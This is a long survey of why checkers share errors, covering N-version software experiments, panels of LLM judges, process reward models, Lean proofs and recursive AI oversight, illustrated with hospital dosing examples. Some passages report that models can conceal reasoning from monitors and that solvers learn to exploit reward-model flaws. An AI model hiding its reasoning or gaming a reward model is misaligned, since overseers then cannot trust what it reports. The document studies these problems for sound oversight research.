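### Choosing people who find different things hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately work in different ways. If method A has difficulty θA and method B has difficulty θB, then:

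P(both wrong) = qA × qB + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is negative if the cases that are hard for one checker tend to be easy for the other. The pair can then do better than two independent checkers.

Suppose reviewers from the newborn unit miss 11% of adult flaws and 1% of newborn flaws. They miss 10% overall, the same as reviewers from adult wards. But if one reviewer of each kind checks the work, the share of flaws that both miss is only 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.01, or 0.55%, about a sixth of the figure for two adult-ward reviewers.

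This result shows what is possible, but not which methods have opposite weaknesses. Two teams that use different programming languages may still forget the same angle. Estimating θ for a new project would take many separate versions of the program, which almost nobody can afford. The hospital's choice is easier because it can guess that a specialist in newborns will notice different things than a surgeon does.

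### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected Knight and Leveson's result. They objected that the programs came from a class project with no required development method and too little testing, and argued that better practice would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six versions in six languages, in which there was only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

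In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated but caused failures on the same inputs. The UCLA group had not published failure rates for the six versions or tested whether they failed independently. A later NASA experiment tested this on 20 programs, and a team that included one of the critics again found that the failures were dependent.

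The evidence clearly supports Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs do not fail independently. It is less clear what a project should do about this. Opponents of N-version programming have often cited their experiment as a reason to avoid the method, but Knight and Leveson never drew that conclusion. In the NASA experiment, groups of three programs failed about a thirtieth as often as single programs, but nobody knows how reliable one program would have become if all the money had gone into testing it. The programs in both experiments were also small and written by students, although the most experienced programmer in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared several faults with others.

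The people running a project can also create dependence between versions. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms in detail. The versions had to produce the same intermediate results so that the system could compare them and restart a failed version with values from the others. Knight and Leveson thought this made the designs practically identical.

Too much separation can also let mistakes through. Airbus used separately written programs in the flight controls of its A320. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software engineers and system engineers, and those conversations catch mistakes in the requirements. Similarly, if the hospital's reviewers can't talk to anyone outside their wards, they are unlikely to hear about a clinic that weighs patients in pounds.

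### AI models make similar mistakes

Someone using AI checkers might seek a second opinion from another company's model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much such models differ by comparing answers from more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, two wrong models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

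Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error. But some pairs agreed much more often than others. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers. On the first set of questions, agreement rose by more than 13 percentage points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with about 2 points if they shared a developer. On the second set, higher accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer 7 and a shared architecture 8. Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Better models still make fewer mistakes, so this is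 no reason to choose weaker ones, but the mistakes that remain are harder for another good model to catch.

The same problem affects a single AI judge. Kim and colleagues used models to grade each other and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same developer. Judges also underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking their correct answers wrong. A judge that makes the same error as an answer's author will mark that answer correct. Any comparison of checkers should therefore include the claim's author, because a checker that shares the author's errors adds little.

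### Nine judges in detail

Kohli measured how often two models are wrong together, which their agreement on wrong answers doesn't show. The study used the panel of nine AI judges mentioned earlier, which came from seven model families. In two of the three main tests, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, the judge chose the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

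| Test | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted if independent | Nine judges count as | Ten people count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.5 | 4.0 |

On MNLI, the panel of nine judges scored 22 points lower than independent judges would have. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

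People shared fewer errors than the models, but the comparison is biased in the people's favor. It uses ten people and nine models, and it treats the people's majority answer as correct, so when most of them misread a sentence, the misreading isn't counted as an error.

Kohli attributes only about 7% of the shortfall on MNLI to hard items. The calculation groups items into three sets by how much people disagreed about them, so it measures difficulty for people. But an item can be easy for people and hard for every model. Eckhardt and Lee's model concerns difficulty for the checkers themselves, which could account for much more of the shortfall.

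Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The correlation between judges' errors averaged about 0.44 within the same family and 0.39 between different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. A panel made up of the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

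More complex ways of counting the votes did little better. Giving more weight to accurate judges raised the score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. Estimating each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without using the correct answers, lowered it to 70.7%. When judges make the same error, their agreement can easily make them look more reliable under this method. Across all the tests, including a fourth on comparing chatbot answers, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

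In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found much the same with newer models. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% right, while the majority vote got 84.3%, a lower score than four of the individual models achieved. Voting among models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have reached about 98%. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

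If 15 models guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. At least one of the actual models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so this result doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers.

### Giving one checker a different job

Another approach is to have one model check another's work instead of answering the same question. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) built a system in which two AI roles look for quotations for or against a claim and a third, the auditor, judges what each quotation proves. In an early version, one model filled every role. It reached a verdict on 50 of 100 claims, and 22 of those verdicts were wrong. The same model had also got all 22 of those claims wrong when it judged them alone.

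They then tried an auditor from a different company on 300 new claims. The system's verdicts were correct 79% of the time with the original auditor and 77% with the new one. Changing the auditor also did not make the system's verdicts more independent of a single judge's. A test of this size could have missed a modest improvement. Every model also read the same evidence, so the new auditor could not have found anything missing from it.

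Asking one small model five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 196. Repetition can remove some random errors with little compute, but it can't do much about a mistake that the model makes every time.

The auditor in this system does not see whether the other roles think a quotation supports the claim. Earlier research had found that a model's score moves towards one it has been shown, even after the model is told to disregard it. People have a similar weakness. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw no explanation. The nurses who heard their colleague's answer before double-checking a dose faced the same risk. Two people who both read the author's explanation first may share an error that neither would have made without it. A simple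 precaution is to have each checker record a verdict before seeing anyone else's.

### When a panel is still worth having

Verga and colleagues (2024) found that panels of smaller, varied models did better than a single large judge on six datasets. According to Kohli, they compared the panels with an average judge, and a panel can beat its average member without beating its best one. Kohli's judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI and scored 72.0% as a panel, about the same as the best judge alone. The 15 models in the Colombian study averaged 74.6% and scored 84.3% as a panel, which was below the best model.

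A panel is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which checker is best. Finding the best one requires cases with known answers, and for someone who has enough of them, a single checker may be cheaper and more accurate than the panel.

Some evidence also supports taking the correlation into account when combining votes. CARE (2025), a method that models what the judges have in common, reduced errors in the combined verdicts by up to 25%. Kohli argues that such methods face the same limit as the others, but tested only a simpler one that weights judges by their correlations. That method closed 21% of the gap on one test and did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

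Kohli's argument is too strong, because the effective number describes a plain average of the judges, and a good method can use other patterns. When all nine judges were wrong on MNLI, about half the time they saw a contradiction where there was none. A method that learned to discount that verdict could correct some unanimous mistakes. It would need labelled examples, though, and even a 25% cut in errors would raise the MNLI panel's accuracy only to 79%, far below the 94% predicted for independent judges.

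### Testing checkers with planted flaws

Since neither separate work nor a different developer guarantees different errors, the only reliable way to find out is to test the checkers together. One way is to plant flaws on purpose, as the nursing trial did with medication errors:

1. Collect realistic flaws, including some from past incidents, and put each one into an otherwise sound piece of work. Add some cases with no flaw.
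2. Have every checker judge all the cases, without seeing the others' verdicts.
3. Record who misses each flaw and who objects to sound work.
4. Start with the best checker, then add the one who catches the most of what is still missed.
5. Test the chosen group again on new flaws, because the first results will make it look better than it is.

Comparing checkers takes less effort when the cases contain planted flaws, because every case gives the checkers a chance to miss something. In ordinary work, good checkers make so few mistakes that comparing them takes thousands of cases.

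Suppose the hospital plants 100 flaws in dose calculators, and its best reviewer misses ten of them. There are three candidates for second reviewer:

| Candidate | Flaws missed out of 100 | Missed out of the first reviewer's ten |
|---|---|---|
| Another surgeon | 11 | 6 |
| Pharmacist | 14 | 3 |
| Newborn specialist | 20 | 1 |

The newborn specialist is the weakest of the three on their own but the best addition. If the hospital added the surgeon, six flaws would get past both reviewers, but only one would if it added the specialist. Ten flaws are too few for the hospital to be sure of the difference between the specialist and the pharmacist, which is one reason for the second test.

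This way of choosing works only if a single objection is enough to stop the approval. In a majority vote among three, the two surgeons could outvote the specialist. But acting on every objection produces more false alarms. If five checkers each independently object to 5% of sound calculators, together they will delay about 23% of them. The hospital should therefore ask objectors to point to the flaw, so that someone can look at it. A bare vote gives no one a flaw to examine, so a panel can include someone with the right answer and still reach the wrong verdict.

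If every checker misses a flaw, the fault may lie in the material, and adding another checker would not fix it. Among the hardest questions for the fifteen models in the Colombian study, two were about a government resolution that the models had never been given, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

The test also covers only flaws that someone thought of planting. Knight and Leveson point to a study of eight program versions in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures. They suggest that people who write tests tend to overlook the same things as people who write programs. It therefore helps to have people outside the group being tested choose some of the flaws. A nurse from the outlying clinic might well plant a weight in pounds, a flaw that neither of the hospital's reviewers would think of.

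## Checking a chain of reasoning step by step

A chain of reasoning is a claim made of steps, each of which can use the results of earlier ones. Checking the steps can expose a bad argument for a right answer, which checking the answer alone can't do. It also works when nobody knows the right answer. But the checker needs a rule for judging steps that follow correctly from a mistake, and a checker who misreads the question the same way the author did may approve every step.

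### How a process reward model works

A *process reward model* (PRM) is an AI model that scores each step of another model's reasoning. To build one, developers collect step-by-step solutions and label each step as right or wrong, usually with help from people or another AI model. They then train a language model to predict each step's label from the question and the solution up to that step. The trained PRM gives each step a probability of being right. Developers use these scores to choose among finished solutions, to drop bad solutions while a model is still writing them, or to reward good steps during training. An *outcome reward model* does the same job but is trained only on whether final answers were right.

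*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something false or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The researchers labelled the steps before the first major mistake correct and the rest incorrect. A model then wrote 96 solutions to each test question, and the researchers compared ways of choosing one.

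| How they chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on the answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The figures in the last column are imprecise. The 3.5% falls to 0.5% if both annotators have to see a mistake, and rises to 6.5% if one is enough, so the two reward models may be equally good. The outcome model had apparently learned to check reasoning even though it was trained on final-answer labels. Its scores agreed with those labels 77% of the time and with the step labels 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold in fields other than mathematics, because bad reasoning is less likely to lead to a wrong result there.

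Rewarding a solver directly for right answers gave worse reasoning. When the answers of one model trained this way were chosen by majority vote, 19.8% of the right ones came from reasoning with a flawed step. One of its solutions found the right number of face masks for two days by stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used far more labels and harder problems. Human labellers judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model (PRM), because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. The final PRM, choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, it scored 72.9%, against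 63.8% for an outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

Those two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of supervision. In a smaller experiment that trained both kinds on the same solutions, using labels from the large PRM instead of human labels, process supervision still did clearly better.

### Scores for finding the first mistake

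A PRM can help choose good answers without being able to locate the error in a bad solution. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests for this ability directly, using 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error, if any. The checker has to identify that step or report that there is no error. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a checker that approves everything gets zero.

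On ProcessBench, a 2024 test of finding errors in math solutions, the best process reward model (PRM) scored 56.5, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. Some PRMs trained on automatic labels scored only around 30. Those labels rate a step by how often a model continuing from it reaches the right answer. This is a poor guide on hard problems, where models often reach the right answer despite a mistake. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained an error on the easiest set of problems and 51.8% on the hardest.

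Most of the 2026 work on ProcessBench concerns small PRMs, which need little enough compute to score huge numbers of steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports a score of 40.2 for a 7-billion-parameter PRM that learned only from final answers. In November, *GPRM* (2026) listed 70.4 for an existing PRM of the same size. These scores are little evidence of how well the best available checkers perform. A general model had already reached 87.9 two years earlier, and the strongest models are now so much better at mathematics that ProcessBench is probably easy for them.

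Newer benchmarks extend the task to pictures and sound. On VisualProcessBench, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) raised the score of a standard PRM from 59.8 to 62.2. In *AudioProcessBench*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models check reasoning about audio clips. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 63.5 at finding the first error, compared with 2.6 for random guessing. The benchmarks calculate their scores differently, so we can't use these numbers to compare the difficulty of pictures, sound and mathematics.

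### Is a step right if it follows from a wrong one?

Take this question. A child weighs 44 pounds and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram every six hours. The syrup contains 30 mg per millilitre. If a kilogram is 2.2 pounds, how much syrup does the child need in a day? The answer is 40 ml, but a solver writes:

1. The child weighs 44 kg.
2. One dose is 44 × 15 = 660 mg.
3. That is 660 ÷ 30 = 22 ml of syrup.
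4. A dose every six hours means four doses a day.
5. Four doses are 4 × 22 = 88 ml.
6. The child needs 88 ml a day.

Only step 1 misreads anything. Steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 use its result correctly, and step 4 doesn't use it at all. A final-answer check would report that 88 isn't 40, with no hint of where to look. The labelling rules would report the following:

| Rule | Step 1 | Steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 | Step 4 |
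|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only whether a step follows from the text before it | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Stop at the first error | Wrong | No label | No label |
| Label the whole solution so far | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Mark steps that build on the error | Wrong | Wrong, with the same cause as step 1 | Right |
| Mark inherited errors separately | Native error | Accumulation error | Right |

The first rule gives the solution five passes out of six, which is misleading because the solution would more than double a child's dose.

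Lightman and colleagues mostly stopped labelling at the first error, and ProcessBench requires finding only that error. One wrong step is enough to reject the solution, and labellers avoid arguing about whether "44 × 15 = 660" is right when the 44 is wrong. But nobody checks the later steps. If the solver had also miscounted the doses in step 4, the labels wouldn't show it, and someone who fixed only step 1 would still get a wrong answer.

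Uesato and colleagues labelled each step by whether the solution contained an error up to that point, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the same rule. These labels are clear even for steps after a mistake. For a single solution, they hold the same information as the first-error rule, since every step after the first error is automatically labelled wrong. They have an advantage in training because a wrong final answer means there is an error somewhere, so a PRM can learn from answers alone.

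To reach a verdict on a whole solution, the researchers took a weighted average of the error probabilities at each point, giving more weight to higher probabilities. They had first used the highest probability alone, but the PRM learned to evaluate only the finished solution and gave the same useless value at every earlier step. The weighted average scored 40.2, against 38.1 for the next best answer-only method they tested. They acknowledge that the labels are still noisy, because a right answer can follow from flawed reasoning.

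Labelling everything after an error as wrong also ignores solvers who correct themselves. Suppose our solver adds a seventh step: "The weight was in pounds, so the child weighs 20 kg and needs 40 ml a day." The solution ends correctly, but the rule still marks it wrong unless someone first removes the abandoned steps. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) concedes that the rule may not match real reasoning.

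Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, deal with this by giving each step two probabilities. The *break* probability is the chance that the step spoils valid reasoning, and the *repair* probability is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. Then:

P(valid after the step) = P(valid before) × (1 − break) + P(invalid before) × repair

If step 1 has a break probability of 98%, every later step has one of 2%, and steps 2 to 6 repair nothing, the solution has a 1.8% chance of being valid after step 6. If step 7 has a repair probability of 90%, that chance rises to about 90%. In tests by Gan and colleagues, this approach beat an established PRM by 5.6% on average when guiding a search for solutions, and by 2.1% when training a solver. The human labels they used stop at the first error, so their model must have learned about repairs mostly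 from final answers.

The last two rules in the table cover errors that carry into later steps. AudioProcessBench marks a later step wrong if it uses an earlier error as a premise, and gives it the same error type. If one step reports a dog bark that isn't in the recording and a later step picks an answer because of it, both count as errors about whether a sound exists. A step that restates the position without building on it can still be right.

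Under its instructions, the AI annotators count an error only if a later step or the final answer relies on it. If our question had asked only for the number of doses per day, "The child weighs 44 kg" would pass. This rule makes sense for explaining a wrong answer, but it would be dangerous if someone later copied the weight from the approved solution.

Mukherjee and colleagues mark inherited errors separately, using the distinction between native and accumulation errors described earlier. These labels are the most useful for someone repairing the solution, who can see that step 1 needs correcting, four steps need redoing and step 4 can stay. They also take the most work to produce, because someone must first establish which earlier steps each step uses. As with claim graphs for factual text, a missing link would let a spoiled step pass.

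### Where the error began

A checker who reads forwards may not notice an error until its consequences look strange. Someone who has forgotten the word "pounds" could accept the first five steps, then object to step 6 because 88 ml is a lot of syrup for a child. The objection is justified, but step 6 is the wrong place to make the correction.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, try to trace an error back to the step where it started. A language model checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it gives a valid basis for the next step. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model splits that part of the reasoning into smaller pieces and checks again. It then lists up to five steps where the error could have started, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. Finally,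 it picks the most likely source.

The benefit depends on how far errors propagate through the chain. On the smallest number puzzles, the method scored 98.4%, below a forward-only checker's 99.4%. On the largest, it scored 56.5%, compared with 46.6% for the forward-only checker.

On the school problems from ProcessBench, it made almost no difference. When the published accuracies on flawed and sound solutions are combined, three of the four models tested improved on the forward-only checker by about one point at most, and the fourth did very slightly worse. The gains were larger on medical reasoning, from 2 to almost 20 points, but all four models also rejected more sound solutions. One model identified the faulty step in 40% of flawed solutions, up from 28%, but accepted only 71% of sound solutions, down from 82%. That change may be worthwhile if a doctor reviews every objection, but harmful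 if an objection automatically discards the work.

*GPRM* also uses later steps to judge earlier ones, so it needs a complete solution before it can score any step. Using it to guide a solver midway therefore requires writing out the rest of the solution first.

### Turning step scores into one score

To compare solutions, a PRM's user needs a single score for each solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores. By the chain rule described earlier, the product is exactly the probability that every step is right, even if the steps are dependent, as long as each score is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier steps are right.

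This condition is easy to get wrong. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines a step's score as a prediction from the question and the earlier steps. The PRM reads those steps, but they may be false. Stopping the labels at the first error solves this, because every labelled step then follows only correct ones.

If each label covers the whole solution so far, each score already includes the risk from earlier steps, and multiplying the scores counts that risk repeatedly. Suppose each of six steps has a 95% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The whole solution then has a 0.95⁶, or 74%, chance of being right. Under whole-solution labels, the six scores would be 95%, 90%, 86%, 81%, 77% and 74%, so the user should take the last score rather than the product of all six, which is 34%.

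A common alternative is to take the lowest score. With whole-solution labels, that gives the right answer here, because the last score is the lowest. With scores for single steps it gives 95%, which is only an upper limit. It can also reverse a ranking:

| Solution | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps at 95% each | 77% | 95% |
| 20 steps at 98% each | 67% | 98% |

Lightman and colleagues note that the product is slightly biased against long solutions. If the scores are accurate, this bias is appropriate, since a long solution has more chances to go wrong. It is unfair when a solver has merely split easy work into many lines and the PRM scores each line slightly below 1. The choice between the product and the minimum hardly mattered in their test, where the product got 78.2% of problems right and the minimum 77.6%, a difference of three problems out of 500. When they counted "neutral"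 steps as wrong, the minimum did slightly better.

The larger risk is that the PRM makes the same mistake at every step. If it reads the syrup question correctly, it might score step 1 at 2% and the other five at 98%, which gives a product of 1.8% and a minimum of 2%. If it also overlooks "pounds", all six scores are 98%. The product is then 89% and the minimum 98%, so neither rule can reveal the error.

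Some of these errors are easy for a person to make too. In a problem from Lightman and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solver counted five ways for the two to exchange the same colour, but there are ten, because Bob's bag then holds two balls of the colour Alice moved. The PRM accepted both the count and the resulting probability of 1/6, which should have been 1/3.

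Using the same model to solve and to check makes shared errors more likely. In AudioProcessBench, the two best open models were both worse at checking their own reasoning than other models' reasoning. Errors may also be correlated in *GPRM*, which feeds each verdict into the judgement of the next step, so an early mistake could influence later verdicts.

These weaknesses matter even more when a solver is trained on PRM scores. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the solver can learn to exploit systematic flaws in the PRM, raising its scores without improving its reasoning. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore focuses on reducing the number of wrong steps that a PRM accepts, even if the PRM then rejects slightly more correct steps.

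Before seeing the solution, a checker could write down the facts given in the question and what has to be found. They could then compare that note with step 1 and catch the error involving pounds, whatever the step scores are.

### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker replaces the PRM's judgement with fixed rules. Lean, a widely used one, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms, its definitions and the stated assumptions. This is about as reliable as checking individual steps can be. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one somebody meant to prove.

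Suppose the solver translates the syrup problem as "if a child weighs 44 kg, and the dose and syrup are as given, the child needs 88 ml a day". This is true, and Lean would certify it. The misreading is now in the statement instead of the proof, and Lean doesn't check whether the statement matches the original problem.

Definitions can cause subtler trouble. Lean's natural numbers don't go below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a programmer uses them for doses in milligrams and defines "the dose is right" as "the recommended dose minus the correct dose is 0", every underdose passes. Contradictory assumptions also cause trouble, because anything follows from them. A programmer who mistakenly assumes that a patient weighs both more and less than 10 kg can prove that any dose is safe.

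People still have to read the statement, its assumptions and its definitions, though these are often much shorter than the proof. It helps to test the statement on cases with known answers, including some that should fail, and to show that at least one real case meets all the assumptions. Testing it on an underdose would expose the subtraction error.

### Reasoning that is not on the page

Step-by-step checking covers only the steps a model writes down. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that written reasoning need not match what happens inside the model, where most of the computation takes place. They thought this was especially important where a model might deceive.

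In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models can solve more hard problems without showing any reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their visible reasoning reveals when asked to. A checker could therefore approve every written step and miss the consideration that decided the answer. The institute still considers visible reasoning valuable because no other method can fully replace it yet.

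A checker could also examine the computation that produced each step. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, replaced parts of a small Llama model with components that are easier to interpret. For each written step, they mapped which components influenced the output, and they trained a classifier to recognise the maps of wrong steps. Given one wrong and one right step, the classifier rated the wrong one as more likely to be a mistake 92% of the time on synthetic arithmetic and 70% of the time on school word problems. Guessing would give 50%, and the best of the other methods they tried got 76% and 63%.

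None of those other methods was a PRM that reads the step, so the comparison doesn't show that looking inside a model works better than reading its steps. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in the word problems, the classifier would also have to flag about 80% of the right ones. The method takes too much computing for everyday use, and the patterns that signal a mistake differ between kinds of task. It also looks for mistakes in the steps the model wrote, not for reasoning the model left out.

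## Using AI helpers to check each part

A person who can't judge a piece of work alone can have AI models check parts of it. Two proposals from 2018 also use the judgements to train the next, stronger model, which then helps with harder work. An error that all the helpers share can therefore end up in the model they help to train.

### Two ways to build on helpers

In ordinary reward modelling, people rate an AI system's outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the system to score well on it. This breaks down when people can't rate the outputs. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed recursive reward modelling as a way round this:

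1. Train helpers on evaluation tasks that people can judge unaided.
2. Have a person use the helpers to judge a harder task.
3. Train the next system on those judgements.
4. Use that system as a helper for a still harder task, and repeat.

Their example is training an AI to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, but helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel. The method assumes that many of the tasks people care about are easier to judge than to do.

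In *iterated amplification*, the helpers answer questions instead of judging answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a process in which a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and copies of the improved model help with harder questions. For instance, to compare two transit system designs, some copies might estimate costs while others look for risks.

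Christiano and colleagues need the split only to help "at all", since a team of copies that does 10% better than one copy still gives the model something to learn. Leike and colleagues want the split to cover every aspect of the task, because the new system could do anything with an aspect that nobody evaluates. An incomplete split can be good enough for improving a model's average answer, but a safety check needs an exhaustive one.

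Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A program split the questions into subquestions, and training called this program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The model learned almost as quickly with amplification as it did from correct answers, although accuracy dropped slightly with each level of splitting because one right answer needed several right subanswers.

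These were favourable conditions, with reliable splits and correct answers to the most basic questions. The program also returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent. That protects against copies that contradict each other, but not against copies that make the same mistake.

### How helpers come to share errors

Helpers may be copies of one model, as in amplification, or may share parameters, as Leike and colleagues allow. Even separately trained reward models can be built on the same pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma, and traced them to the underlying models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of data. Collecting new ratings may therefore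 fail to remove a bias that came from the underlying model.

A reward model can also pass its biases to every helper trained with it. Bowkis and colleagues add that the errors left after training for human approval tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect AI agents to start designing the measures of safety that other agents optimise, so a flaw in one measure could spread through all the later work.

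A bad split misdirects every helper that works from it. For example, if the split leaves out whether the dose calculator allows for kidney function, no helper will check that. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the split and another look for omissions. This should catch some gaps, but two agents that learned from the same ratings may well overlook the same thing.

### An example with three helpers

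Suppose a hospital trains an AI system to write dosing programs, and it writes 900 sound ones and 100 dangerous ones. Three helpers check each program, and each helper misses ten of the dangerous ones. For simplicity, assume they never reject a sound program. The hospital keeps only programs that pass all three checks and trains a new system to write programs like them.

If the helpers' errors are independent, all three miss a dangerous program 0.1% of the time. On average, 0.1 of the 100 dangerous programs gets through, so about one in 9,000 of the programs kept is dangerous.

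Now suppose the same reward model trained all three helpers and never rewarded them for questioning units. Five of the dangerous programs assume weights are in kilograms, but the clinic uses pounds, and every helper passes all five. Each helper also independently misses five of the other 95, so its error rate is still 10%. But five dangerous programs now get through instead of 0.1.

At the second level, the new system writes another 1,000 programs with the same mix of flaws as the ones the hospital kept. Three copies of that system serve as the new helpers.

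| Dangerous programs | Separate errors | Inherited bias |
|---|---|---|
| In the first 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Left after the first check | 0.1 | 5 |
| In the next 1,000 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Left after the second check | Almost none | 5.5 |

The first column assumes that the new helpers' errors are independent again, which is optimistic for copies of one model. In the second, the new helpers have learned from programs that ignore pounds, so they pass such programs too. Adding more levels of the same kind wouldn't remove the flaw.

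Training can also make an inherited bias worse. Suppose the reward model gives slightly higher scores to programs that don't stop to ask nurses about units, so a program with the pounds flaw outscores every sound one. If one draft in 180 has the flaw, and the new system writes 200 drafts for each job and submits the one with the highest score, the chance that the submitted program has the flaw is 1 − 0.9945²⁰⁰, or about 67%.

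### Summarising a book in layers

Book summarisation was an early large test of this approach. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3, which could read only about 1,500 words at a time. They cut each book into about 200 passages on average, and the model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing between pairs of them at single steps in this process. Working on a single step took them less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a whole book.

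For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 on more than 15%, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. Ratings for whole books were lower than those for any of the separate summarising tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors building up through the levels.

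Labellers couldn't catch many of these errors because they compared each summary only with the text or summaries it was written from, not with the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. A higher-level summary that repeated the proposal would match its input, so even a careful labeller would approve it.

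This is inferential dependence between levels. The method also assumes the passages can be summarised separately, although the model saw earlier summaries for context. Wu and colleagues point out that a minor detail in a mystery novel may become important only later. They thought fewer errors might have built up if labellers could consult the book, but this would have made the work harder, and GPT-3 could not have read enough text at once.

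More training at the upper levels didn't solve the problem. A model trained only on the first part of the tree did about as well as one trained on all of it, and the last version trained on the whole tree was worse than the one before. The researchers couldn't explain the decline. They found that labellers agreed less often when working from less coherent summaries, so errors at the bottom may also have made the feedback at higher levels less reliable.

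### AI critics and the flaws they miss

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested a single level of help. Labellers looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight criticisms written by a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that a person had planted. Labellers found this flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The criticisms they submitted were about equally likely to be valid in both cases, so the help didn't just lead people to submit more criticisms.

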